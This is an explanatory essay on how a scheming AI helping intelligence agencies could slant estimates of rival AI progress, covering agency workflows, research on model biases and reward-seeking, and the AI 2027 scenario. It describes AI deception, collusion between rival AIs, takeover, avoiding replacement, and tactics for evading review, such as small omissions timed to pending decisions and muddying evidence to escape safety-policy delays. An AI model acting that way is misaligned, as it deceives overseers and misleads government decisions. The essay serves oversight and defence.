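# How a scheming AI could slant intelligence on rival AI progress, and how agencies can protect those estimates

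## How agencies estimate rival AI progress, and where AI models enter the work

Governments try to work out how far rival states have got with artificial intelligence (AI), how much computing power they have and what they mean to do with it. Foreign laboratories keep much of the evidence to themselves, so intelligence agencies produce estimates, which are reasoned judgements about things they cannot observe directly, each with a stated level of confidence. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in a journal of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), Martin describes intelligence work as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to gather information and make sense of it for them.

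*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) traces CIA worries about Soviet AI research back to 1964. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, now translate, sort and summarise material inside American intelligence agencies, and the CIA wants them to help write the conclusions. An AI system may therefore help judge how good other AI systems are, and if it had hidden aims, it could bias the answer. Nobody has publicly documented a case of this, and the worry rests on what such a system could do in that role.

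### Misaligned, scheming, untrusted

A misaligned AI system is one whose aims differ from those its developers and users intended. Developers shape a model's aims by rewarding outputs that score well in training, rather than by writing the aims out line by line, so the model may acquire tendencies they did not intend. Much misalignment is visible, as when a chatbot flatters its users.

Scheming is the narrower case in which a misaligned system deliberately and secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Researchers have provoked such behaviour in experiments, though the conditions differed from those in an intelligence agency. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than usual, because a scheming system would also behave well when it expected to be tested.

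A model is called untrusted if its users cannot rule out that it is scheming. The label describes what the users know, so even an honest model is untrusted if nobody can show that it is honest.

A slant pushes an estimate consistently in one direction, through false statements, selective use of evidence or emphasis. Ordinary mistakes tend to partly cancel out because some make the rival look stronger and others weaker, while the errors from a slant add up. A slant can also arise without scheming. A model that handles English better than Chinese might unintentionally underrate Chinese work, and a reviewer who saw only the finished text could not distinguish this from scheming.

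### One estimate, from source to reader

America's lead in AI is the number of months by which China's best models trail America's. The illustration below applies the usual stages of intelligence work to estimating that lead. It does not describe how any agency has made this estimate.

Agencies first collect evidence by recruiting people with access, photographing sites from satellites, and intercepting messages. For AI, companies hold much of the evidence. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, argued in September 2026 that competition with China calls for different intelligence targets because so much of the relevant information is in the private sector. Some of it is public, including research papers, job advertisements, and models that Chinese firms release for anyone to download. The CIA's OSIRIS platform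 already uses language models to condense large volumes of open material like this and to answer analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. Unreleased models are harder to assess, and an agency may have to rely on one engineer's account of them.

Most of the collected material is in Chinese, and most of it is useless. Language models can translate it and decide what an analyst should read. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that translation was among the uses the CIA tested in 2025. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is also interested in AI for this work. Its cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, has talked of using AI to get analysts "to the nuggets" faster, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies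 Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). A slant would arguably be hardest to notice at this stage. Analysts can check a bad translation against the original, but a report that the software ranks four-thousandth never reaches them, so they can't dispute what it means.

Analysts then estimate how far one side trails the other. If an American model first reached some score on a programming test in January and a Chinese model matched it in August, the lag on that test is seven months. If three tests give lags of four, seven and thirteen months (invented figures), the average is eight, but dropping the third test as unrepresentative lowers it to five and a half. An analyst could defend either choice without saying anything false. The analyst must also allow for what each side has built but not released, and decide how far to believe the engineer. A language model can run the comparison, suggest explanations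 for a gap, and argue for or against leaving a test out. It can also frame the question before the analyst has formed a view, which may matter more than its answers.

Drafters condense the analysis into a few key judgements, the report's headline conclusions, which are often all a senior reader sees. A key judgement might read, "China's best models likely trail America's by six to nine months; we have moderate confidence in this judgement." Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the American rules for analytic writing, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55, so a drafter who replaces the first phrase with the second lowers the stated odds. The CIA wants to use AI at this stage too. In a speech on 9 April 2026, reported in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said that AI "coworkers" will "help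 draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards".

Reviewers apply the directive's nine standards, which include whether analysts described the reliability of their sources, separated evidence from assumption and considered alternatives. Colleagues check the draft, and other agencies comment and may dissent. These checks are useful for testing the reasoning but weaker for testing which evidence was selected, because a reviewer mostly sees the evidence that reached the file. If one model both wrote the draft and compared it with the standards, the comparison would add little protection against that model. The Cipher Brief also notes that rigorous analysis is harder to speed up than data handling. If drafts arrive faster but reviewers work at the same pace, the reviewers can let the queue grow or read less carefully.

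Last, a briefer takes the result to the people who will act on it. Sherman Kent, a veteran of America's wartime intelligence service, considered usefulness to the decision-maker a key test of an assessment, according to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*. To be useful, a briefing usually has to be short. In the published threat assessment of March 2026, the American agencies identified China as "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That phrase gives China's rank but not the size of the gap between China and the United States. A language model can shorten a long report to such a phrase, or prepare answers to questions a president might ask next, and in both tasks it again chooses what to leave out.

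### How far adoption has gone

Ellis gave the fullest public account in an April speech, saying that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reported only that AI generated the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder, summarising Politico, called it fully autonomous. None of the three names the report's subject or readers, or says whether anyone checked it before it went out. The episode is good evidence that the CIA is willing to let a model write a whole report, but we can infer little from it about how the agency produces its most important estimates.

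Ellis expects AI co-workers in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reported. Within a decade, the agency plans to have officers manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

Ellis also gave an assurance that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that people will go on making the important decisions. There is no reason to doubt that this is the policy, but it covers less than it may seem to. An analyst who approves a key judgement makes the decision, but may be relying on documents that AI selected and translated, and on a first draft that AI wrote. Whether the analyst is then in control depends largely on how often he or she checks the originals, which the public accounts of the speech don't specify.

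Without AI, the CIA would still miss things, because human analysts also skip documents and have biases. The case for using models to sort foreign text is strong, and it gets stronger as the volume of text grows. But if the same model runs in a hundred places, its errors will tend to be less varied than those of a hundred human sorters, because every copy tends to miss the same things, and a scheming model would miss them on purpose.

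The agencies are under orders to adopt AI quickly. In June 2026, President Trump directed them in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to give national security staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay", and gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules accordingly. The memorandum also calls for testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. Congress separately requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, as Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* explains. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*. By September, Ellis said the CIA was already giving its officers advanced models. The NSA planned a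 new AI centre, to be fully working in January 2027, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own service, intended to build "agents and agents with agents", in the words of its chief AI officer.

Meanwhile, demand for estimates of foreign AI is rising. In the same White House memorandum, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on threatening foreign AI, from the hardware to the policies that govern it. Ellis said in April that the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, partly to follow how China uses advanced AI.

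There is much less public evidence about agencies outside the United States. Semafor reported that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in its work in 2024. There is no obvious equivalent of Ellis's speech from China's services, so outsiders can only guess how much they rely on language models to judge American progress. If they do, a scheming model could slant their estimates in the same way.

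### Who makes the estimates and who uses them

The CIA is one of several American agencies that write such estimates. The Director of National Intelligence heads all of them and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton has held the post since 3 August 2026, after a career in corporate law, financial regulation and federal prosecution, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department and not an intelligence agency, also contributes. It tests AI models, including Chinese ones, and publishes results that analysts and politicians can cite.

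In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to assess how adversaries may develop AI, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. A report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

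Some in Washington want the Pentagon to track rival AI more closely. A June 2026 amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would create a Pentagon cell to continuously monitor and assess adversaries' AI. A proposal in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) would add progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military.

The newest user of these estimates is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Clayton in charge, with three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The vice president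 and the defence secretary are members, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first steps were mostly domestic. It commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" among the subjects, and Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other failures. Its first case was a test model from the American company Anthropic that had submitted visa applications, Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December its members met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House.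 The companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

None of that is a study of China. Yet Trump's stated purpose for the Force is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World", and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Advice based on that premise needs an estimate of the lead. Clayton oversees the agencies that produce that estimate and also chairs the Force, one of its main users. This arrangement could help, since he can ask the analysts directly how sure they are, but it also removes an outside reader who might have doubted the estimate. The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, though the White House may extend its work or hand it to a government agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief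 Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

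## What a scheming system would gain, and which way it would slant

A scheming system would gain from a false estimate only if the estimate changed a decision that mattered to its aims. For several plausible aims, it would do best to exaggerate China's AI, since fear of losing a race is a common argument for building and using AI faster. For others, it would do better to understate China's AI, and a reviewer who looked only for exaggeration would miss this.

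Nobody knows what aims a misaligned model would have, so an analysis has to start from aims that many different systems might share. Keeping itself running, gaining resources and stopping people from changing its goals would help a system achieve most other goals. Researchers call these intermediate goals instrumentally convergent, and *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, describes tests of AI agents built around them.

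### From aims to directions

The table covers a model that helps an American agency estimate Chinese AI. For a model helping a Chinese agency, the countries would be reversed. Each row is an inference about what a model with a given aim would gain, and none describes observed behaviour.

| Aim | Slant that would usually serve it | Why | When the opposite would serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider deployment | Overstate China's AI | If Chinese ministries and armed forces seem to rely on AI, holding back looks costly | A frightening report might lead officials to restrict powerful AI at home too |
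| Looser oversight | Overstate | A short lead makes each month of safety testing look expensive | A strong China might push America into a treaty with inspections, and a weak one would not |
| More compute | Overstate China's chips | A large Chinese build-out is an argument for a larger American one | If the question is how much Chinese laboratories achieve per chip, high efficiency makes extra chips look less necessary |
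| Avoiding replacement | Understate | If China is far behind, the developer has less reason to rush out a successor | If officials might withdraw the model over safety doubts, a strong rival makes withdrawal look reckless |
| Protecting China's AI | Understate | A programme that looks weak attracts fewer export controls and less sabotage | A reputation for strength might deter an attack |
| Weakening China's AI | Overstate | Alarm strengthens the case for controls and sabotage | Officials might drop controls that seem to have failed |

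The last two aims depend on an American model having a stake in a Chinese one, which could happen in several ways. If a Chinese laboratory trained its model on the American model's outputs, or stole a copy, the two models might share aims. Two models with different aims might also strike a bargain. Without shared aims or a bargain, the foreign AI would be a competitor for control of the future, and a scheming system would have much the same reason as a government to want it weakened.

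Even for a single aim, the direction of the slant can depend on what an honest analyst would have said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials require six months of safety tests whenever they think America's lead is over nine months, and waive the tests otherwise. If the honest estimate is ten months, a model that wants to avoid the tests only has to lower it to just under nine. If the honest estimate is seven months, officials will waive the tests anyway, so the model has no reason to lie. Now suppose the officials also order a rushed successor whenever the lead falls below four months. A model that wants to avoid both the tests and the successor would want an estimate between four and nine months, so it would understate a lead above that range and overstate one below it.

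Each estimate in the example leans one way, but over several years the errors could cancel out, and an auditor who averaged them would find nothing wrong. The auditor would do better to check which decision was pending at the time of each estimate and whether the error favored the outcome that would benefit the system.

A scheming system that gained from a race would also have reason to limit its exaggeration. A little fear of China makes officials more likely to support a faster build-out, but too much might lead them to support a military strike, and a war between America and China could destroy the data centres the model runs on. The system would therefore probably try to keep officials worried but not desperate, and its slants might be moderate enough to pass for ordinary differences of opinion.

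### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of AI development in which exaggeration works extremely well, though they admit that much of it is guesswork. It has two endings, and the episode below comes from the one in which America keeps racing.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a model called Agent-4, which develops its own aims and secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve them. OpenBrain's oversight committee has to decide how much autonomy to give Agent-5. Agent-5 can predict which evidence would make the committee stop, and it makes sure none appears. The committee grants it more autonomy. The members need little persuading, partly because China is only a few months behind.

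China's leading AI company, DeepCent, is by then three months behind. The Chinese leader, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning, and the race continues. Nobody had to falsify the gap, because it was short enough to justify haste and was still a lead, which justified refusing the treaty.

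Within months, Agent-5 is on its way to becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It mostly follows the rules. A few critics say it arguably plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests, but their evidence is circumstantial and others ignore them. In early 2028, DeepCent's newest model works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different aims, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

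Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that DeepCent's models are helping China to develop robots, drones, interceptors, better hypersonic missiles and the means to launch an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons within a few months that can resist all of these. Senior officers set aside their unease about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment across the armed forces and the arms industry. The Chinese AIs are making the same argument in Beijing.

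Both governments set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both under international monitoring. The deal is a sham because Consensus-1 inherits the aims of the two misaligned systems, and it waits before turning on the humans.

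The story leaves open whether the warning about Chinese weapons was true when Agent-5 gave it, but it soon becomes true because each country arms in response to the other. If an exaggerated estimate provokes a rival into building the weapons it describes, anyone who checks later will find those weapons and conclude that the analysts were right.

The scenario is weak evidence that anything like this will happen. Agent-5 is far more capable than any human adviser, and its victims have handed over nearly everything before it tells them about the weapons. A real agency would look for the factories on satellite photographs. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also imagine Agent-5 being used for military intelligence, where it would process the data that close to a million people handle today. The photographs would give much less protection if the same system analyzed them.

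### Leanings in current models

Nobody has reported an AI conducting a campaign like Agent-5's. But researchers have measured biases in AI systems, several of which could skew an estimate of a rival's AI even if the system has no hidden plan.

The most direct evidence about motives comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. In reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader scores highly and produce that. The two behave identically as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers intended. The study distinguished them by changing what the model believed about its grader.

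The researchers took two copies of one model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced the same coding problem, which they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers measured reward-seeking as the rate of broken promises in the first copy minus the rate in the second. A model that followed its developers would break more promises in the second copy, making the result negative.

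For a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points. For a version from earlier in the same training run, they were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16. More training had apparently made the model more responsive to its grader. In a separate experiment on coding style, the researchers compared another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating ones. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

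A reward-seeking model in an intelligence agency would slant its estimates of China's AI progress towards whatever its graders seemed to like. It would overstate that progress if reviewers had given alarming drafts higher marks, and understate it if they had preferred reassuring ones. Officials who already believed that the race was close might then treat an estimate that agreed with them as confirmation.

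A reward-seeking model may have no aim beyond approval, so reward-seeking alone is not scheming. Højmark and colleagues distinguish such a model from one that seeks approval to protect something else, such as its freedom from modification, but they can't tell the two apart with their measurement. The o3 versions had also had no safety training, and the tests covered only programming. It is a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same tendency would appear when a model drafts key judgements.

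Other studies have looked at whether models favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, degrees, careers and start-ups, without mentioning AI in the questions. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the models' five-item lists, usually in first place. That could be good advice, so they also asked for numbers they could check against American government records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11 per cent on average and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5 per cent. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI one, raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent, although the AI jobs paid only 2.7 per cent more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes awarded, by about 28 per cent more than for neighbouring computing subjects.

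An analyst who asked one of these models how many AI specialists China trains each year might well get too high a figure. The effect on estimates of America's lead is less clear, because a model that inflates American and Chinese AI in the same proportion would not distort a comparison between them, even though its estimate of China alone would be too high. All 11 models erred in the same direction, which suggests a common cause, such as enthusiastic training text, and makes it unlikely that each model had its own secret plan.

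Models may also favour themselves, which would push the other way. Some models can't identify themselves when reached through a developer's programming interface, so Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, could tell GPT-4o that it was either ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. They then asked it and a Gemini model to rate job candidates who had praised one of the two AIs, and security software and medical chatbots built on one of them. The answers favoured the option linked to the model's supposed identity 65.6 per cent of the time. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased lowered this only to 64.9 per cent.

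If an intelligence agency used an American model with this leaning to grade a Chinese one, the grade would probably be too low. The researchers stress that their results don't imply that the models have agency. The preference also reversed when one line of the instructions changed, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting secret aim. Both models are now old, so an intelligence agency would need to repeat the test on whatever model it uses.

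Judging a rival's AI involves deciding which sources to believe, and the trust a model says it places in a source is a poor guide to whether it will rely on that source. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo and Mok, 2026) found that eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the same models saw the past performance of both and had to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even if it had done worse. A model weighing an engineer's report against an automated test might therefore discount the engineer, even while rating human sources as more trustworthy.

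A model's leanings about countries matter more for estimates of a rival's intentions than for estimates of its technology. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score, from 0 to 100, two bland proposals for a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the foreign power said to support each proposal changed. In half of the experiment the models gave only a number, and in the other half they also had to give a short reason.

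| Model | US-backed, number only | China-backed, number only | US-backed, with reason | China-backed, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

The three American models marked China's proposals down whether or not they had to explain their scores. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, did so only when it had to explain them. The sample was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and backer, and some distrust of a Chinese-backed system for sharing cyber data may be sensible. But an analyst who asked only about a proposal's merits would get an answer that also reflected the model's view of China. Asking for reasons is a natural way to check a model, but here it changed the scores and, in DeepSeek's case, created the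 gap between China's proposals and those of other backers.

An older study found a different asymmetry in advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models from 2024 a set of 400 scenarios, varying which country was asking for advice. In crises with two options, three of the models advised America and Britain to use force more than half of the time, and no model did so for China, Russia or India. CSIS's summary, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, attributes the pattern to training data. Loyalty to the developer's country doesn't explain it, since one of the three models was Qwen2, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. These models have long been superseded, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study is still a useful warning that the recommended response can be slanted even when the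 estimate of the rival is sound.

A model could have any of these leanings without wanting anything. Findings conflict on the separate question of whether models have preferences that could drive behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. They found stable preferences that were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. The training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, which included one for leisure.

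Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They first had seven models rank outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. Then they set writing and translation tasks in which the best entry would supposedly bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, because a plain appeal for effort produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time.

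This is fairly good evidence against the idea that any preference a model expresses will leak into its work. It is weaker evidence about scheming, which would involve choosing what to put in a report rather than trying harder at it. The models also did worse work when success would fund something generically harmful than when no outcome was at stake, and the judges preferred the work done for the harmful cause only 40.5 per cent of the time. A model could conceivably do the same on an intelligence task that resembled something its training had discouraged, and the user would see only a mediocre report.

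### How seriously to take the threat

Some researchers think the evidence for scheming is much weaker than its reputation suggests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares the search for scheming to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those projects produced wonderful stories, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Funding collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

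The critics see similar faults in research on scheming. Much of it rests on anecdotes. In one famous example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, but a researcher had suggested using the site and had done the browsing. Many studies also lack proper controls. In one experiment on hiding abilities, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. The critics also complain that the field has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and that words such as "pretending" assume the conclusion. They add that the researchers are a close-knit group, mostly convinced that very powerful AI is near, and may see scheming because they fear it.

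This criticism is strong, and some of the better recent work supports it. Hopman and colleagues (March 2026) systematically varied the conditions in four realistic settings and found almost no scheming by default. The highest rate was 3 per cent, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage ambition could raise the rate a lot, but instructions copied from real products rarely did. Models do sometimes evade oversight in stress tests. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found far more scheming when they gave a model a long-term goal, although they had kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed.

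However, the complaint about controls no longer applies to all of the evidence. The o3 experiment compared opposite conditions, with about 300 runs in each, and the researchers had checked their method on models whose aims they knew. The experiment doesn't demonstrate scheming, but it makes it harder to explain everything as role-play or chance, because the model's behavior depended on what it believed its grader would reward.

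Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that scheming may be neither impossible nor unlikely in future models, and that they want better research because they take the risk seriously. An agency can accept nearly all of their argument and conclude that a particular model is probably not scheming. But the model would still be untrusted, and a false estimate of a rival's AI might do enough harm to justify precautions against unlikely causes.

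AI may also add little to a problem that people already create. An armed service that wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. An AI company can point to a strong China to argue against regulation. A chip exporter would rather have officials believe that China can make its own chips, since export bans then look pointless. American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the late 1950s arose without any scheming AI. At present these human interests are surely the larger source of slant, and an agency that guarded against its software while ignoring its contractors would have its priorities wrong.

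But agencies have long experience with human interests. Readers know to discount an air force's count of enemy bombers, and a rival service with its own budget to defend will often dispute it. People also change jobs, fall out and talk to journalists, so large conspiracies are hard to sustain. Agencies can't infer a model's aims, if it has any, from its place in an organisation. If several agencies use the same model, they may all receive the same slant and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

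The two sources of slant can also reinforce each other. If a model overstated China's progress, people who profit from that conclusion would readily support the estimate, perhaps in good faith and without wondering where it came from. A slant against powerful interests would meet more resistance. Reviewers therefore have reason to be most careful with findings that suit an influential customer, which is good practice whether or not an AI was involved.

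The last objection is that a competent schemer would not slant these estimates. Presidents, rival agencies and hostile experts scrutinize estimates of Chinese AI, and a system caught lying about them could lose everything. Even Agent-5, in the scenario, breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

Suppose a system gains G if its slant succeeds and loses L if the slant is discovered, and let p be the probability of discovery. The system can expect a net gain from slanting only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means that p must be below G / (G + L). If it would lose fifty times as much from discovery as it would gain from success, p must be under about 2 per cent.

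The risk would surely be higher than that for a false claim about a satellite photograph, and there the objection holds. It is much weaker for choices that an honest analyst might also make, such as dropping an awkward test from an average or ranking a Chinese report too low for anyone to read, because reviewers seldom see the discarded evidence. The truth about a rival's unreleased models may also stay hidden for years, so an error can affect decisions long before anyone could notice it.

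A cautious schemer would therefore prefer small slants to large ones and omissions to lies, and would save them for occasions when the honest answer was already close to changing a decision. That nobody has caught a system doing this is weak evidence that none does. But checks that found only one slant in twenty would deter a system with the stakes in this example, if it knew about the checks and could not tell which of its choices they would examine.

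## Which decisions turn on estimates of a rival's AI

Governments use estimates of a rival's AI in at least six kinds of decision that depend on different facts. Officials considering a pause at home mostly want to know how long their lead is, while those considering an attack want to know how many months they have before it is too late, which they can't work out from the lead alone.

| Decision | What officials need to know about the rival | How the answer can change the decision |
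|---|---|---|
| Regulating or pausing AI at home | Whether it is close behind, and whether it would slow down too | A pause costs little with a long lead and may cost first place with a short one |
| Export controls | How good its AI would have been without the controls | Controls that slowed the rival are worth keeping; controls that did nothing only hurt exporters |
| Government support for a company | Whether its government is paying for a large programme, and how soon that could succeed | A programme near success makes subsidies and waived rules look urgent |
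| More autonomy for military AI | What its armed forces have in service, and how fast those weapons react | If enemy weapons react in seconds, waiting for a human to approve each shot looks dangerous |
| Agreeing a treaty | How far along it is, and whether it could cheat unseen | A government that expects secret cheating won't sign |
| Attacking a rival's project | When the project will succeed, and where it is | A short deadline favours striking now |

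The link between estimates of a rival's AI and decisions about military autonomy rests mostly on reasoning. Suppose an air-defence crew needs 20 seconds to approve a shot. If analysts estimate that enemy drones will give the crew 30 seconds, commanders can keep the approval step. If the estimate is 15 seconds, the step makes the defence useless, and commanders will want to remove it. A comparison of laboratories' best models is of little use for this estimate, which concerns weapons in service. If a report moved from "China's models are nearly as good as ours" to "China's drones are nearly as autonomous as ours", a busy reader might miss the large jump between the two claims.

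### Regulation and export controls after Kimi K3

In July 2026 a Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download for free. Liu (2026) reported in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that it matched the most advanced American models and in some cases outperformed them. The reaction is a recent example of how people use news about a rival's progress to argue about policy.

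Estimates of China's AI progress can also affect the debate over regulation at home. A Bloomberg columnist wrote that China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI firms because they bolstered the firms' case against regulation, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts*. A columnist's remark is weaker evidence than a company's own lobbying would be, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a safety rule delays every American model by three months. A nine-month American lead would shrink to six, but a two-month lead would become a one-month deficit. The rule makes American models equally safe in both cases, so its opponents can argue from the size of the lead without disputing the safety benefit.

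People also drew conflicting conclusions from K3 about export controls. Liu wrote that it renewed questions about whether American controls on chips and other technology work. But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, responded by threatening more restrictions. He said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply, were "on the table", according to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*.

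The better policy depends on how Moonshot built K3. American officials and Anthropic accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and Moonshot denied it. If the accusation is right, K3 is weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers can do on their own with limited chips, and America might do better to guard access to its models. If it is wrong, the case that chip controls have failed is stronger but still not conclusive. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions within two days because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it might have had enough capacity without the controls.

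So a slant in the explanation of a model's success could sway decisions as much as a slant in its test scores. It would also be harder to catch, because the best evidence of how Moonshot trained K3 is inside Moonshot, whereas anyone can download the model and test it.

### Company safeguards that depend on competitors

AI companies tie their own caution to rivals' progress in their safety policies. Anthropic had earlier committed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. According to the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, it dropped that approach in February 2026 because, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

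An appendix says Anthropic will delay development in one relevant situation, when it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". "Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or that it coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research. Anthropic would delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

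Because the delay depends on "clear evidence", a model that wanted to escape it could make the evidence unclear, for example by emphasizing a few ambiguous reports of a secret project. It would not have to show that a Chinese laboratory was close. Anthropic has also committed to matching its competitors' level of protection if it has "strong evidence" that all those with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Doubt about one Chinese company would be enough to release it from that commitment.

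The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts the burden of proof on the case for relaxing safeguards. If another developer develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only "if we are able to rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Unclear evidence would therefore leave the safeguards in place, and a scheming model would need to fabricate convincing evidence to get them relaxed.

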